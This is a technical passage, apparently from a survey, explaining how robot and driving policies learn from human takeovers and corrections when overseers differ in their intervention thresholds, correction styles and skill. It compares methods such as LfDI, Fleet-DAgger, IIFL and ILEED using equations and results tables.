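People don't follow such targets exactly, so Zhu and colleagues also asked them to rate each takeover in hindsight on a four-level scale:

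1. The car had made a minor mistake, such as slowing down slightly.
2. It had made a significant mistake that would cause a crash within 10 steps, had slowed down a lot, or had missed a clear chance to complete the task.
3. It was about to fail unless someone intervened immediately.
4. It had already crashed, or the overseer took over too late to save it.

They chose a coarse scale because people are poor at giving exact numbers. They also let the policy drive some runs unsupervised and automatically gave any failure an α of 4. Late takeovers happened without prompting. Sometimes overseers didn't react in time, or saw a mistake developing but waited to see if the car would recover.

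### Which segments can be compared

LfDI learns its own cost function, c(s, a), by comparing short segments of the record. It ranks one segment as costlier than another only if all three of these conditions hold:

- The first segment ended in a takeover.
- The overseer stayed silent throughout the second.
- The threshold for the first was at least as high as the threshold for the second.

The proof is short. Let C₁ and C₂ be the true total costs of the two segments, and α₁ and α₂ their thresholds. The takeover means that C₁ > α₁, and the silence means that C₂ ≤ α₂. If α₁ ≥ α₂, then

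C₁ > α₁ ≥ α₂ ≥ C₂

so the first segment must have cost more.

If α₁ is lower than α₂, either segment could have the higher cost. Suppose α₁ is 1 and α₂ is 5. If the segment with the takeover has a total cost of 2, the silent segment could still have a cost of 1 or 4. Two segments with takeovers can't be ranked either, because each threshold gives only a minimum cost, and neither can two silent segments, because each threshold gives only a maximum. The rule therefore ranks two segments whenever their thresholds justify it, and only then.

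To apply it to overseers A and B, let danger stand for the cost accumulated so far. A takes over when it exceeds 1 and B when it exceeds 5, so their thresholds are 1 and 5. The possible comparisons are:

| | A silent at danger 0 or 1 (threshold 1) | B silent at danger 0 to 5 (threshold 5) |
|---|---|---|
| A takes over at danger 2 (threshold 1) | The takeover is costlier | No ranking |
| B takes over at danger 6 (threshold 5) | The takeover is costlier | The takeover is costlier |

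The simple takeover rate went wrong in the top right cell. LfDI doesn't compare A's takeovers with B's silence, because B's silence shows only that B's higher threshold had not been crossed.

But the rule only puts danger 3, 4 and 5 below danger 6. It doesn't set their order or rank them as worse than danger 2. In LfDI the window can help. A run that reaches danger 3 has already passed through danger 2, so its total cost is higher as long as the extra step has a positive cost. The steps at danger 3 to 5 are also part of every segment that ends in B's takeover, which raises their estimated cost. If the method instead gave each danger level a separate score, levels 3 to 5 would appear only on the lower-cost side of comparisons, and training could still score them below danger 2.

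Adding three overseers with thresholds of 2, 3 and 4 would directly put all the danger levels from 2 to 6 in the right order. These overseers would take over at danger 3, 4 and 5, and each takeover would rank above every lower level at which the same person did not take over. Once the thresholds are recorded, a team whose members disagree about when to step in gives more information than one whose members agree.

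The rule assumes that all overseers share the same cost function. If one overseer dislikes speed and another dislikes sudden braking, their thresholds apply to different totals and the proof fails. Coarse labels can cause a similar error. If A and someone with a threshold of 3 both rated themselves as level 2, the rule would treat their thresholds as equal. It would then rank A's takeover at danger 2 above the other person's silence at danger 3, which is the mistake it was meant to prevent.

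Silence is also harder to label than a takeover, because the four descriptions apply only to moments when something went wrong. The threshold for a silent segment has to come from the run's target or from a takeover at another time. The comparison is sound only if the overseer was about as attentive during the silence.

### From comparisons to a driving policy

LfDI turns these rankings into a cost function with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of relating scores to the outcomes of comparisons. If the learned costs of two segments add up to S₁ and S₂, the model gives the probability that the first is costlier as

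P = e^(S₁) / (e^(S₁) + e^(S₂))

The training loss is −ln P when the rule ranks the first segment as the higher-cost one. With totals of 3 and 2, P is 73% and the loss is 0.31. If the totals are swapped, P is 27% and the loss is 1.31, so training raises the first segment's cost and lowers the second's. Pairs that the rule can't rank don't contribute to the loss.

The model depends only on the difference between the totals. Adding the same amount to the cost of every step would leave all the probabilities unchanged for segments of equal length, so comparisons can't establish what counts as zero cost. A second loss does this with the expert's own actions. It adds a random disturbance, ε, to an expert action a* and trains the cost function to output the size of the disturbance:

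(c(s, a* + ε) − |ε|)²

The cost function should therefore assign 0 to the expert's action and 0.5 to an action that differs from it by 0.5. Zhu and colleagues call this the noisy-expert loss. The full loss for the cost function is the sum of the comparison loss weighted by β, the noisy-expert loss, and a small penalty on large network parameters.

They then train the driving policy, π, to minimize

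c(s, π(s))² + |π(s) − a*|²

plus another penalty on large parameters. The first term applies in every recorded situation and discourages actions with a high learned cost. The second applies only where the expert was in control, and trains the policy to copy the expert. LfDI can therefore learn from the drift before a late takeover, for which HG-DAgger has no labels.

### Results on three roads

Zhu and colleagues had people supervise a simulated car on a busy four-lane highway, at a roundabout and on a left turn across traffic at an intersection. A run failed if the car left the road, drove on the wrong side or hit another vehicle. They compared LfDI with EIL, HG-DAgger, a method that used only the noisy-expert loss, and one that added people's direct judgments of which of two segments was worse.

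| Method | Highway: distance | Highway: failed | Roundabout: completed | Roundabout: failed | Intersection: completed | Intersection: failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EIL | 130 | 100% | 61.0% | 29.9% | 48.1% | 43.8% |
| HG-DAgger | 510 | 85% | 61.2% | 36.2% | 52.0% | 44.9% |
| Noisy-expert loss | 381 | 84% | 56.3% | 40.1% | 50.0% | 45.3% |
| Direct judgments | 513 | 83% | 65.4% | 31.9% | 50.5% | 45.5% |
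| LfDI | 928 | 34% | 72.2% | 23.6% | 51.3% | 39.9% |

On the highway, LfDI drove almost twice as far as the next-best method. EIL drove fastest and failed every time. When takeovers come late, many of the mistakes that caused them fall outside the window that EIL marks as bad, so EIL learns to treat them as acceptable. Zhu and colleagues tried windows of 5 and 30 steps. The 30-step window didn't work either, because it marked many acceptable steps as bad.

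The gains were smaller on the other roads. At the intersection, LfDI completed slightly fewer runs than HG-DAgger, a difference well within the variation between results, and its failure rate was only five percentage points lower. Other vehicles in this simulator sometimes crash and block the junction, which limits what any policy can achieve. The highway task also had the most data, with over 2,200 takeovers, against about 800 at the roundabout and 1,000 at the intersection. LfDI may need many takeovers to do much better than simpler methods.

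The method with direct judgments used about as many judged pairs as there were takeovers, so learning from comparisons does not by itself explain LfDI's advantage on the highway. But LfDI can pair each takeover with any silent segment that satisfies the rule, which gives it many more comparisons from a similar amount of human effort.

Further tests on the highway show which parts of the method matter:

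| Version of LfDI | Distance | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 928 | 34% |
| Target thresholds instead of overseers' own ratings | 706 | 58% |
| No unsupervised runs | 833 | 50% |
| No noisy-expert loss | 381 | 99% |
| Several cost functions combined | 970 | 28% |

The result with target thresholds is the most relevant to a company that employs overseers, because a target is an instruction, like the ones Tesla gave its test drivers. Labeling takeovers with the target still beat the other methods on this road, but asking people what had actually happened reduced failures further, from 58% to 34%.

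### The effect of delay

To measure how delay affects learning, Zhu and colleagues used Humanoid, a simulated two-legged robot. People can't control it well, so a trained policy acted as the expert and took over when the robot's actions had differed too much from its own. They trained HG-DAgger on three datasets of equal size that differed in how late the takeovers came. The average score was 4,165 with low delay, 3,714 with average delay and 3,343 with high delay. Compared with low delay, high delay lowered the score by about 20% and roughly tripled failures.

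It seems that some patience helps but long delays do harm. Late takeovers may show the policy a wider range of difficult situations, and Spencer and colleagues' best expert wasn't the strictest one. But their strictest expert intervened so readily that the car hardly made any mistakes, whereas even the low-delay expert here allowed some error to build up.

On the high-delay data, LfDI scored 3,863 and the method with direct judgments scored 3,739. Both beat HG-DAgger, but the 124-point gap between them is small compared with their spread of more than 300 points. EIL came last again, with 2,433.

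Delay can do even more damage to methods that learn only from when takeovers happen. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) tested RLIF, which penalizes the step before each takeover, in a simulated spacecraft landing task where the overseer, also simulated, could only stop the run. RLIF landed successfully 62% of the time without delay, 27% to 46% of the time with delays of 4 to 20 steps, and 1% of the time with a delay of 32 steps. The delay moved the penalty onto steps that had nothing to do with the mistake.

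Their own method, RIFT, kept a success rate of 99% or above even with a delay of 64 steps. It takes an existing policy, usually cloned from demonstrations, and changes it to avoid takeovers while penalizing any departure from the original. A misplaced penalty then does less harm, because the original policy still contains information about how to land. When Pronovost and colleagues used a starting policy that had learned only from takeovers, the success rate stayed at around 50%.

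### Who chooses the final level of caution

LfDI's cost function is consistent with both A's takeovers and B's, but it doesn't determine whose threshold the policy should respect. Comparisons show that one segment is worse than another, but not how much speed or progress is worth giving up to avoid the worse one. That tradeoff depends on how heavily the designer weights the learned cost against copying the expert.

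Suppose a policy can't distinguish two similar stretches of road and has to choose one speed, v, for both. On the first, the expert drove at 10. On the second there is no expert data, and the learned cost is equal to the speed. If the cost term has a weight of η, training minimizes

ηv² + (v − 10)²

and the best speed is 10/(1 + η). With η at 0.25, the car drives at 8. With η at 1 it drives at 5, and with η at 4 it drives at 2. An overseer who takes over above 7 would object to the first policy, and one who takes over above 3 would object to the first two. The record and the learned cost are the same in all three cases.

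Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off, noting that very high costs make a policy too conservative. They say that a parameter λ controls it, but in the formula as printed, λ multiplies only the penalty on large network parameters. The learned cost has no weight of its own, so its weight is effectively 1. Doubling all the learned costs would then have the same effect as multiplying that weight by four, so how the cost function is trained also affects how cautious the car is. On the highway, LfDI drove about 5% slower than HG-DAgger, but a different weight could have changed that.

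A company could at least choose openly which overseer's standard the policy should meet, then adjust the weight until that person rarely takes over. LfDI's labels would help check the result, since they record how bad things were at each takeover.

The experiments don't yet show that the method would work for a team. Zhu and colleagues varied the threshold as training progressed and did not compare several overseers supervising the same policy. The later takeovers therefore mostly involved better policies, whereas in a real team a cautious and a permissive overseer might supervise the same policy on the same day. They might also rate the same takeover differently, with one calling a slowdown minor and the other calling it significant.

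LfDI also assumes that whatever the overseer does after taking over is optimal and has zero cost. This is least plausible for the latest takeovers. Under the four-level scale, an overseer can take over too late to prevent a crash, and LfDI would still treat the steps leading into the crash as examples to copy. Many takeovers in Teegavarapu and colleagues' study also broke this assumption.

A very permissive team creates a different problem, because a lack of takeovers rules out little. Pronovost and colleagues tried a simulated overseer who stopped the spacecraft only if it descended too fast near the ground. RLIF learned to stay away from the ground, which avoided every stop but never completed the task, while RIFT landed. The researchers also proved that, as the weight on staying close to the original policy shrinks toward zero, RIFT chooses the policy closest to the original among those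 with the fewest takeovers. When overseers object to less, more of the final policy's caution therefore comes from the people who gave the original demonstrations.

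## Robot fleets whose supervisors correct in different ways

LfDI can handle overseers who agree about what is dangerous but wait different lengths of time before intervening. Overseers can also differ in what they do once they have control, and a record of their thresholds doesn't help with that.

As in the first section's driving example, a policy that averages two overseers who pass an obstacle on opposite sides will hit it. If left is −1 and right is +1, steering at 0 has an average squared error of 1, compared with 2 for copying either overseer. More data from the same two people doesn't help, because the average stays at 0. If the overseer who steers right supplies 70% of the corrections, the average moves to 0.4, so whether the robot clears the obstacle depends on the shift schedule.

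Datta, Hoque and colleagues (2023), in *IIFL*, reproduced the problem in a simulated maze. A program supplied 100 demonstrations, choosing at random whether to pass above or below a large block. The cloned policy failed all 100 test runs because it averaged the upward and downward movements to zero and couldn't get past the fork.

### Sharing a few people among many robots

Conflicts of this kind are hard to avoid in a fleet. Companies such as Amazon, Waymo and Zoox have remote staff who help robots that get stuck, and any of those staff may supply the next correction. *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) formalizes this arrangement as interactive fleet learning. Many robots run the same policy, and a much smaller number of overseers help them one at a time. An overseer either controls the robot remotely or performs a hard reset, which puts a failed robot back in a starting position.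 The remote-control actions go into a shared dataset, and every robot gets the policy retrained on it.

At each step, an allocation rule assigns people to robots:

1. The rule gives each robot a priority score. In the version that Hoque and colleagues propose, failed robots come first, then robots whose policy is uncertain, then robots at risk of failing. A robot with a score of zero gets no help.
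2. An overseer who has started to help a robot stays for a minimum time, which was five steps in the main simulations.
3. After that, the overseer stays only if the robot still has a high priority.
4. Free overseers go to the highest-scoring robots that have no help.

Early in training, this version leaves failed robots idle, so that overseers can spend their time on corrections that the policy can learn from.

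Hoque and colleagues judge a rule by its return on human effort. With N robots and M overseers, this is

(M / N) × total reward / (1 + total human time)

Each completed task earns one unit of reward, and human time is measured in hundreds of steps. If 10 overseers spend 50,000 steps in total helping 100 robots, and the fleet completes 700 tasks, the return is (10/100) × 700/(1 + 500), or about 0.14.

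In simulations with 100 robots and 10 overseers, they reported a return up to 8.8 times higher with their rule than with the alternatives. But on a task with a robot hand, assigning overseers at random was a better way to gather training data. The resulting policy later completed 7,360 tasks without further corrections, compared with 6,033 for the policy trained under their rule.

Because such a fleet is robot-gated, the rule decides when help begins and ends, and individual intervention thresholds no longer affect the record. Those two choices mattered most in the example of overseers A and B. The fleet still has a threshold, but it depends on how many people are free. If 20 robots qualify for help and 10 people are free, only the 10 robots with the highest scores get it. The other 10 continue without anyone having approved their actions. Fleet-DAgger doesn't train on those steps, but a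 method that treats silence as approval would, so what it learned would depend partly on how many people were available.

Even when a rule chooses the moment of intervention, overseers still correct differently, and some of those differences are in caution. An overseer who moves slowly or keeps far away from obstacles puts that caution into the data.

The first limitation Hoque and colleagues list is that their formulation assumes all overseers act alike. In their simulations, all 10 overseers were copies of one trained program. With four real robot arms and two people, their rule had only a small advantage. One explanation they offer is that a person may choose arbitrarily between two equally good ways of pushing a block. The robot then looks uncertain and gets help it doesn't need.

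### When disagreement looks like ignorance

*Active Imitation Learning from Multiple Non-Deterministic Teachers* (2020) had analyzed this trap two years earlier. When two teachers recommend different optimal actions in the same situation, a learner that imitates both perfectly will give each action a probability of 50%, which is as uncertain as it can be between two options. If it asks for help whenever it is uncertain, it will keep asking in that situation forever.

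The paper splits the variance of the recommended action into two parts:

total variance = average variance within each teacher + variance between the teachers' averages

If one teacher always answers −1 and the other always answers +1, the variance within each teacher is 0 and the variance between them is 1. If both teachers pick −1 or +1 at random, the variance within each is 1 and the variance between them is 0. The total is 1 in both cases, so a learner can tell them apart only if it has a record of which teacher gave each answer. The paper's learner keeps this record, builds a numerical description of each teacher, and gives that description to its policy network as an input.

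Neither part of the variance shrinks as the learner gets more data, because both describe the teachers. The learner's ignorance should shrink, but measuring it separately takes a lot of computation. On a small grid with two teachers who disagreed, a rough estimate of ignorance rose during training because it included their disagreement. The estimate began to fall only when the researchers used 50 samples for each calculation.

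APIL, the paper's method, avoids the measurement by predicting progress. After each training run, it labels a step "continue" if the agent went on to finish close to the goal or cut its distance from the goal by at least half between two later requests for help. It labels the other steps "ask", and a second network learns to predict these labels. Teachers have to report the distance to the goal each time they help, which is easy in a simulator but often hard elsewhere, as the paper acknowledges.

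On the grid, every route led to the goal, so the agent never needed to ask for help. APIL was the only method tested that learned this from every kind of simulated teacher. In a harder task, the agent followed written directions through photographed houses. With one consistent teacher, APIL asked for help 27.8% of the time and succeeded in 35.2% of tests. With two teachers who disagreed, it asked 29.6% of the time and succeeded in 35.7% of tests. A method that asked whenever it was uncertain which action to take did so 27.1% of the time with one teacher and 34.5% with two. Disagreement therefore wasted some of the teachers' time on this task, but much less than the two-teacher example might suggest.

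### A model that can keep both answers

Datta and colleagues also studied a robot fleet but dropped the assumption that all overseers act alike. They let each person have their own policy, as long as it is close to optimal. The robots share one model trained on pooled data instead of learning a separate policy for each person, and the model has to represent several good actions at once.

IIFL, short for Implicit Interactive Fleet Learning, uses an energy-based model. Instead of putting out an action, the model takes in a situation s and a candidate action a and puts out a number E(s, a), called the energy. A low energy means that the action suits the situation. The energies turn into probabilities as follows:

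π(a | s) = e^(−E(s, a)) / Z(s)

Z(s) is the sum of e^(−E) over all possible actions, and it makes the probabilities add up to 1. If steering left and steering right each have energy 0 and driving straight has energy 4, the probabilities are 49.5%, 49.5% and 0.9%. During training, the model compares each recorded action with eight alternatives. The loss falls when the recorded action has lower energy than the alternatives, so both left and right can end up with low energies. To act, the robot searches for the action with the lowest energy.

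The robot also has to detect when it needs help. HG-DAgger's "doubt", the spread of several networks' outputs, is unreliable for this here. Ordinary networks trained on plenty of left and right turns will all learn to drive straight at the obstacle, so doubt will be low just before the crash. Energy-based models may pick opposite sides of the obstacle, which makes doubt high even though each model has found a safe route.

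Datta and colleagues instead compare the full probability distributions of two models, π₁ and π₂, which they train on different random samples of the data. In familiar situations, both models should give low energies to the same actions. In unfamiliar ones, they have nothing to imitate and will probably differ. Jeffreys divergence measures the difference:

D = average under π₁ of ln(π₁/π₂) + average under π₂ of ln(π₂/π₁)

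Calculating Z directly would mean adding up e^(−E) over every possible movement of the arm, which is impractical. Fortunately, D doesn't require it. From the definition of π,

ln(π₁/π₂) = E₂ − E₁ − ln Z₁ + ln Z₂

ln(π₂/π₁) = E₁ − E₂ − ln Z₂ + ln Z₁

Z₁ and Z₂ don't depend on the action, so averaging over actions leaves them unchanged. They have opposite signs in the two lines and cancel in the sum:

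D = average under π₁ of (E₂ − E₁) + average under π₂ of (E₁ − E₂)

The computer estimates both averages by drawing sample actions from each model. Suppose left and right are the only actions. At a familiar fork, both models give both actions an energy of 0, so D is 0 and the robot doesn't ask for help, even though each model is evenly split between left and right. In an unfamiliar place, one model might give left an energy of 0 and right an energy of 2, while the other does the reverse. Each average is then about 1.52, and D is about 3.05. Robots with a high D get help first, followed by robots that need a hard reset.

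### Cubes, blocks and computing time

In the maze, an energy-based model trained to imitate the demonstrations got past the fork but then failed in every run when simulated wind blew it off course. IIFL, which also learned from corrections, succeeded in all 100 runs.

Datta and colleagues then tested overseers with different styles in two larger experiments. In the first, 100 simulated arms had to stack one cube on another. Ten scripted overseers belonged to four groups, and each group had its own way of grasping the cube. In the second, four real arms had to push a block to the far side of a square obstacle, with two people helping. When both routes were equally long, one person always pushed the block clockwise and the other always pushed it counterclockwise. The table gives the average results of three runs:

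| Method | Cubes stacked | Blocks delivered | Hard resets in block pushing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | 0.3 | 2.0 | 51.0 |
| Energy-based model, no corrections | 0.0 | 20.3 | 35.3 |
| Fleet-DAgger with ordinary networks | 7.0 | 7.0 | 47.3 |
| IIFL with random allocation | 0.0 | Not tested | Not tested |
| IIFL | 26.7 | 36.3 | 37.0 |

IIFL stacked nearly four times as many cubes as the ordinary networks and delivered about five times as many blocks. In block pushing, the energy-based model without corrections outperformed the ordinary networks with corrections. A policy that can only average corrections evidently gains little from them when they come from two people who disagree.

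The cube result is weaker evidence about learning because the researchers froze the policy while the overseers helped. The experiment therefore compares the starting policies, which came from 10 demonstrations, and the choice of which robots to help. That choice mattered, since IIFL stacked no cubes when it assigned overseers at random. In block pushing, the policy learned from corrections, but there were only two overseers, and IIFL needed about as many hard resets as the model without corrections.

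The method is much slower than an ordinary network. A training step takes 18 times as long, and choosing an action takes 82 times as long, which added about half a second per action on the processor used. Estimating uncertainty takes 340 times as long, but still less than a second for 100 robots.

An energy-based model gives lower energy to more common corrections. If 70% of the corrections at a fork go right and 30% go left, a well-trained model's energy for right will be lower by about ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85, and a robot that always takes the lowest-energy action will always go right. If most overseers steer close to people and a few keep their distance, this robot will pass close to people, whereas averaging the corrections would move it slightly further away.

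### Asking new teachers to match the old ones

It may be cheaper to prevent the conflict before it enters the data. Gandhi, Karamcheti and colleagues (2022), in *Eliciting Compatible Demonstrations for Multi-Human Imitation Learning*, start with a policy trained on one skilled operator and score each new action by how well it fits. In a familiar situation, the score is

1 − min((policy's action − new action)² / λ, 1)

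For the task of fitting a square nut over a peg, λ was 0.4, so a squared difference of 0.1 scores 0.75 and a difference of 0.4 or more, also squared, scores 0. In an unfamiliar situation, where several copies of the policy disagree, every action scores 1 because any example is useful there.

Adding incompatible demonstrations made the policy worse. The starting policy for the square nut task succeeded 38.7% of the time. More demonstrations from the same operator raised this to 54.3%, while demonstrations from the least compatible other operator lowered it to 27.3%. Removing the low-scoring actions from the incompatible demonstrations brought the success rate back to 37.3%.

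A network that could represent two strategies didn't reliably solve the problem. When such a network also learned from the least compatible operator, its success rate at putting a hammer in a drawer fell from 11.3% to 6.7%. Gandhi and colleagues explain that when a new style makes up only a small part of the data, the retrained policy may follow the old style for most of the task and then switch to the new one. IIFL's results with two people might therefore not apply to a fleet in which a newcomer supplies only a few corrections.

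They also built an interface that guides new demonstrators. People first watch five runs in the original style. While they demonstrate, a light shows green for compatible actions and red for incompatible ones. If more than 5% of the steps are incompatible, the system rejects the demonstration and shows the three worst stretches next to an original demonstration.

Four people used this system to teach a real arm to slide a fried egg from a pan onto a plate. The original operator tilted the pan forward, but some newcomers tilted it sideways. The starting policy succeeded 60% of the time. Adding five unguided demonstrations from one person lowered this to 30% on average, while adding five guided ones raised it to 85%. Everyone gave the unguided demonstrations first, so practice may explain part of the gain. In a simulated task where each of 16 people was assigned to one condition, the gap was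 smaller, at 15.7% with guidance and 9.6% without. Guidance also helped three of four people in a test with HG-DAgger interventions, without noticeably changing how often they intervened.

Datta and colleagues object that this approach prevents the robot from learning other valid solutions and depends on people following the suggestions. Gandhi and colleagues say their biggest assumption is that the first dataset shows the right way to do the task. If cereal goes into the bowl before milk in that dataset, the system will steer everyone toward that order.

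The same thing would happen with caution. If the first operator moves a knife quickly past a bystander's hand, a later overseer who takes a wider path will see a red light. The policy would then keep the first operator's standard, even if everyone hired later was more careful. Asking people to match makes sense when the choice is arbitrary, such as which side of a nut to grasp, but the score doesn't measure whether a choice is arbitrary or considered.

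### Fleets in 2025 and 2026

*Value as Memory* (2026) groups Fleet-DAgger with two newer systems, SiriusFleet and ARMADA, that allocate operators or request them only when necessary. In *ARMADA* (2025), robots detect their own failures and share a pool of operators. After two rounds of retraining, the rate of human intervention fell by 23.3 percentage points, compared with 8.8 for the earlier system Sirius. However, ARMADA's rate had more room to fall because it started higher, as the way the system rewinds robots adds to the operators' work.

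As policies improve, one person may be enough for many robots. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) measured how long a single robot ran and how long a person spent correcting it on four tasks. On a test-tube task, the robot needed 42 seconds of help in 1,365 seconds. At that rate, ten robots would keep one operator busy about 31% of the time (10 × 42/1,365). For the easiest task, the same calculation gives 8.5%. These figures are extrapolated from one robot, and they don't show how long robots would wait when several needed help at once. A fleet with one operator would have no conflicting correction styles, but every correction would reflect that person's habits.

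The largest of these studies, *Learning from Fleet Experience* (Chao Yu, Shu'ang Yu and colleagues, 2026), suggests that relying on one person can be a serious problem. The team trained two-armed robots on five tasks, including assembling a stool and packing a phone into its box. They began with demonstrations and then used HG-DAgger on several robots at once. At this stage the operators decided when to intervene, so their own thresholds affected the data.

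They filtered the interventions in several ways before training on them:

- They kept only runs that ended in success.
- They used a one-second sequence of actions only if a person had chosen every action in it.
- They dropped the first few sequences of each takeover, because people often hesitate or move abruptly as they take control.
- In each training batch, they ignored the examples that the policy predicted worst. They had noticed that about 5–10% of examples had unusually high errors.

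Yu and colleagues acknowledge that a high error doesn't prove a human action was wrong. If one operator has an unusual but valid style, this filter could remove that operator's corrections more often than others'. They couldn't easily check this from the record they describe. It marks whether a person or the policy chose each action, but they mention no label identifying the person.

The table gives success rates in percent for the three harder tasks, with the same collection time per robot:

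| Task | Before corrections | 1 robot | 4 robots | 8 robots | 16 robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone charging | 15.8 | 0.8 | 59.2 | 59.2 | Not reported |
| Stool assembly | 63.3 | 1.7 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 63.3 |
| Phone packing | 1.7 | 1.7 | 32.5 | 65.0 | 67.5 |

A policy trained on corrections from one robot almost lost its ability to assemble a stool. Yu and colleagues suggest that it may have fitted itself too closely to that robot's surroundings and one operator's behavior. Pooling corrections from larger fleets worked much better at first, but the gains stopped as the fleets grew, and on stool assembly they reversed. The researchers suspect that people could not monitor so many robots properly. Conflicting correction styles could have the same effect, but larger fleets also supplied more data, and the experiment doesn't separate these causes.

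After this stage, the robots learned without corrections in fleets of up to 96. Operators reset the scene, watched for safety problems and marked each run as a success or a failure. When a run failed, the training system looked for similar moments in successful runs and trained on those more often. On phone packing, the success rate rose from 79.2% to 98.3%. Six people who controlled the robot remotely averaged 75% on the same task, with individual rates from 25% to 95%.

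Removing corrections eliminates conflicts between correction styles, at least in the new data. But the policy now imitates the robots' own successful runs, including any with near misses. How careful it becomes depends on what the operators count as a failure. In the final tests of a flower-arranging task, written rules counted a run as a failure if the robot moved the vase more than 2 centimeters or made no progress for more than 8 seconds. If the operators used the same rules during training, nothing would have taught a robot that nudged the vase by 1 centimeter on every run to stop doing so.

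## Estimating each teacher's reliability from demonstrations

The fleet record that Yu and colleagues describe doesn't identify the operators. When a record does identify them, a training method can estimate how reliable each operator is and give the more reliable ones more influence.

### Six operators of different skill

Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, released robomimic, a set of recordings that later researchers have often used to test such methods. For four of the tasks, six people each gave 50 demonstrations per task by remotely controlling simulated robot arms. Two of the people were experienced ("better"), two were adequate ("okay") and two were inexperienced ("worse").

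The researchers trained policies on different combinations of these people. One task was to pick up a square nut and place it on a rod. The table gives success rates in percent for plain behavior cloning and for a version with a memory of recent steps:

| Operators | Plain cloning | Cloning with memory |
|---|---|---|
| Worse | 22.0 | 39.3 |
| Okay | 27.3 | 45.3 |
| Better | 58.7 | 66.0 |
| Worse and okay | 28.7 | 55.3 |
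| Worse and better | 46.7 | 73.3 |
| Okay and better | 56.7 | 74.0 |
| All six | 52.7 | 78.0 |

Adding the worst operators' data to the best operators' data lowered plain cloning's success rate by 12 points but raised the other method's by 7. On an easier task, putting a can in a bin, plain cloning fell from 83.3% to 76.0%. Poor demonstrations therefore contain something useful, but not every method can extract it. Memory may help because the last few steps show whose style a demonstration follows, which lets the policy continue in that style.

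A single experienced operator also recorded 200 demonstrations of the nut task. With these, plain cloning succeeded 78.7% of the time and cloning with memory succeeded 84.0% of the time. Both did better than with 300 demonstrations from the mixed group. All these rates are somewhat inflated because Mandlekar and colleagues reported the best policy from each training run.

The less skilled operators took longer to finish the tasks, but a careful operator might too.

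### A weight for each person and situation

ILEED, a method that Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, developed, estimates skill without any grades. It assumes that everyone is trying to follow the same good policy, π*, but sometimes chooses at random. If there are K possible actions, the probability that demonstrator i takes action a in situation s is

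ρᵢ(s) π*(a | s) + (1 − ρᵢ(s)) / K

The weight ρᵢ(s) is 1 if person i follows the good policy perfectly in situation s and 0 if they act at random. The method computes it from two lists of numbers, one for how much the situation requires each of several skills and one for how good the person is at each skill. It multiplies the matching entries, adds the products and converts the total x to a weight with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

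Nobody has to supply the good policy or the weights. Training chooses both together to make the recorded actions as likely as possible, by minimizing the average of

−ln[ρᵢ(s) π*(a | s) + (1 − ρᵢ(s)) / K]

over all recorded steps. For continuous actions, such as the movements of a robot arm, a low weight means that the person's actions spread more widely around the good ones.

Beliaev and colleagues give an example in which a robot can go left, straight or right. In a certain situation, the good policy goes left 80% of the time and takes each of the other actions 10% of the time. Demonstrator C does exactly this. Demonstrator D is poor at the skill the situation requires and has a total of −1.79, which gives a weight of 1/7. D therefore goes left with probability 1/7 × 0.8 + 6/7 × 1/3 = 0.4, and takes each of the other actions with probability 0.3. A policy cloned from the pooled data would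 average the two demonstrators and go left only 60% of the time.

With the right weights, ILEED recovers the 80%. When D goes straight, the loss is −ln 0.3, or 1.20, compared with −ln 0.1, or 2.30, if the method treated D as fully reliable. That step also affects the shared policy about 1/21 as much as the same step from C.

The data from this situation alone would equally fit a good policy that always goes left, with weights of 0.7 for C and 0.1 for D. Another situation in the example rules this out. It requires both C's strong skill and C's weak skill, and C never goes left there. Someone who chose at random even occasionally would sometimes go left, so C's weight there must be 1. Since C is weak at one of the skills, only a very high score on the other can produce that weight, so C must also be fully reliable in the original situation. Beliaev and colleagues proved that the good policy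 can be recovered when situations overlap in ways like this, provided the method is given the skills each situation needs.

ILEED outperformed the competing methods in 21 of 23 settings, by 7% on average. In one simulated game, one of ten demonstrators was competent and the other nine almost always acted at random. ILEED scored 0.91, close to the competent demonstrator's 0.95, while cloning scored 0.18. One expert can have more influence than nine bad demonstrators if the nine make random mistakes, because random mistakes don't consistently favor any other policy.

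In another test, each of three demonstrators was good at one of three tasks and acted almost at random on the other two. The learned policy scored 0.70, compared with 0.44 for the best demonstrator. It scored 0.19 when each person was given a single weight.

The evidence from human data is less clear. Beliaev and colleagues used a single weight per person in these tests because letting it vary with the situation didn't help. On the robomimic nut task, ILEED beat cloning with memory by about 7 to 8 percentage points when the data came from two operators of the same grade, and by about 3 to 4 points when it came from two operators of different grades. With all six operators, the two methods tied at 78.0%. The gain shrank as the groups became more varied, which suggests that it didn't come mainly from telling skilled people from unskilled ones. It may instead have come from better use of small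 datasets, since the number of demonstrations also grew from 100 to 300 across these comparisons.

ILEED also estimated the skill of chess players from their endgames. It ranked five groups of players in the same order as their ratings, with weights from 0.921 for the weakest to 0.933 for the strongest. Chess suits this estimate because everyone is trying to win and a rating records how often they do, whereas a rating can't determine how much room a car should leave when it passes a cyclist.

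### Finding good actions by asking who took them

People's mistakes often follow a pattern, which ILEED's random choice describes badly. A weak driver, for example, might cut the same corner every time. *Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduces LEOS-IL, which replaces random choice with an unknown bad policy that all demonstrators share. Each demonstrator i has one skill level, αᵢ, which is the share of their steps that come from the good policy, and the rest come from the bad one.

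The steps have no quality labels, so the method starts with who took each step to work out which ones are good. If Eva follows the good policy 90% of the time and Finn 10% of the time, and both supply the same amount of data, a good step is nine times as likely to be Eva's as Finn's. A network trained to predict who took each step therefore also learns something about how good the step is.

LEOS-IL builds this link into the network. The network gives each step a score, x, which is the estimated probability that the step is good. A fixed formula then turns the score into a guess about who took the step. If everyone supplies the same amount of data, the probability that it was demonstrator i is

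[αᵢx + (1 − αᵢ)(1 − x)] / (the sum of the same expression for all demonstrators)

For Eva and Finn, the probability that a step with score x came from Eva is 0.1 + 0.8x. If 74% of the steps of a certain kind in the data are Eva's, their score must be 0.8. The method needs demonstrators who differ in skill. If Eva and Finn were equally skilled, the formula would give 50% for every score, and we couldn't infer anything about a step's quality from who demonstrated it.

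The skill levels are unknown at first, so training alternates between the scores and the levels:

1. Give each demonstrator a random skill level between 0.1 and 0.9.
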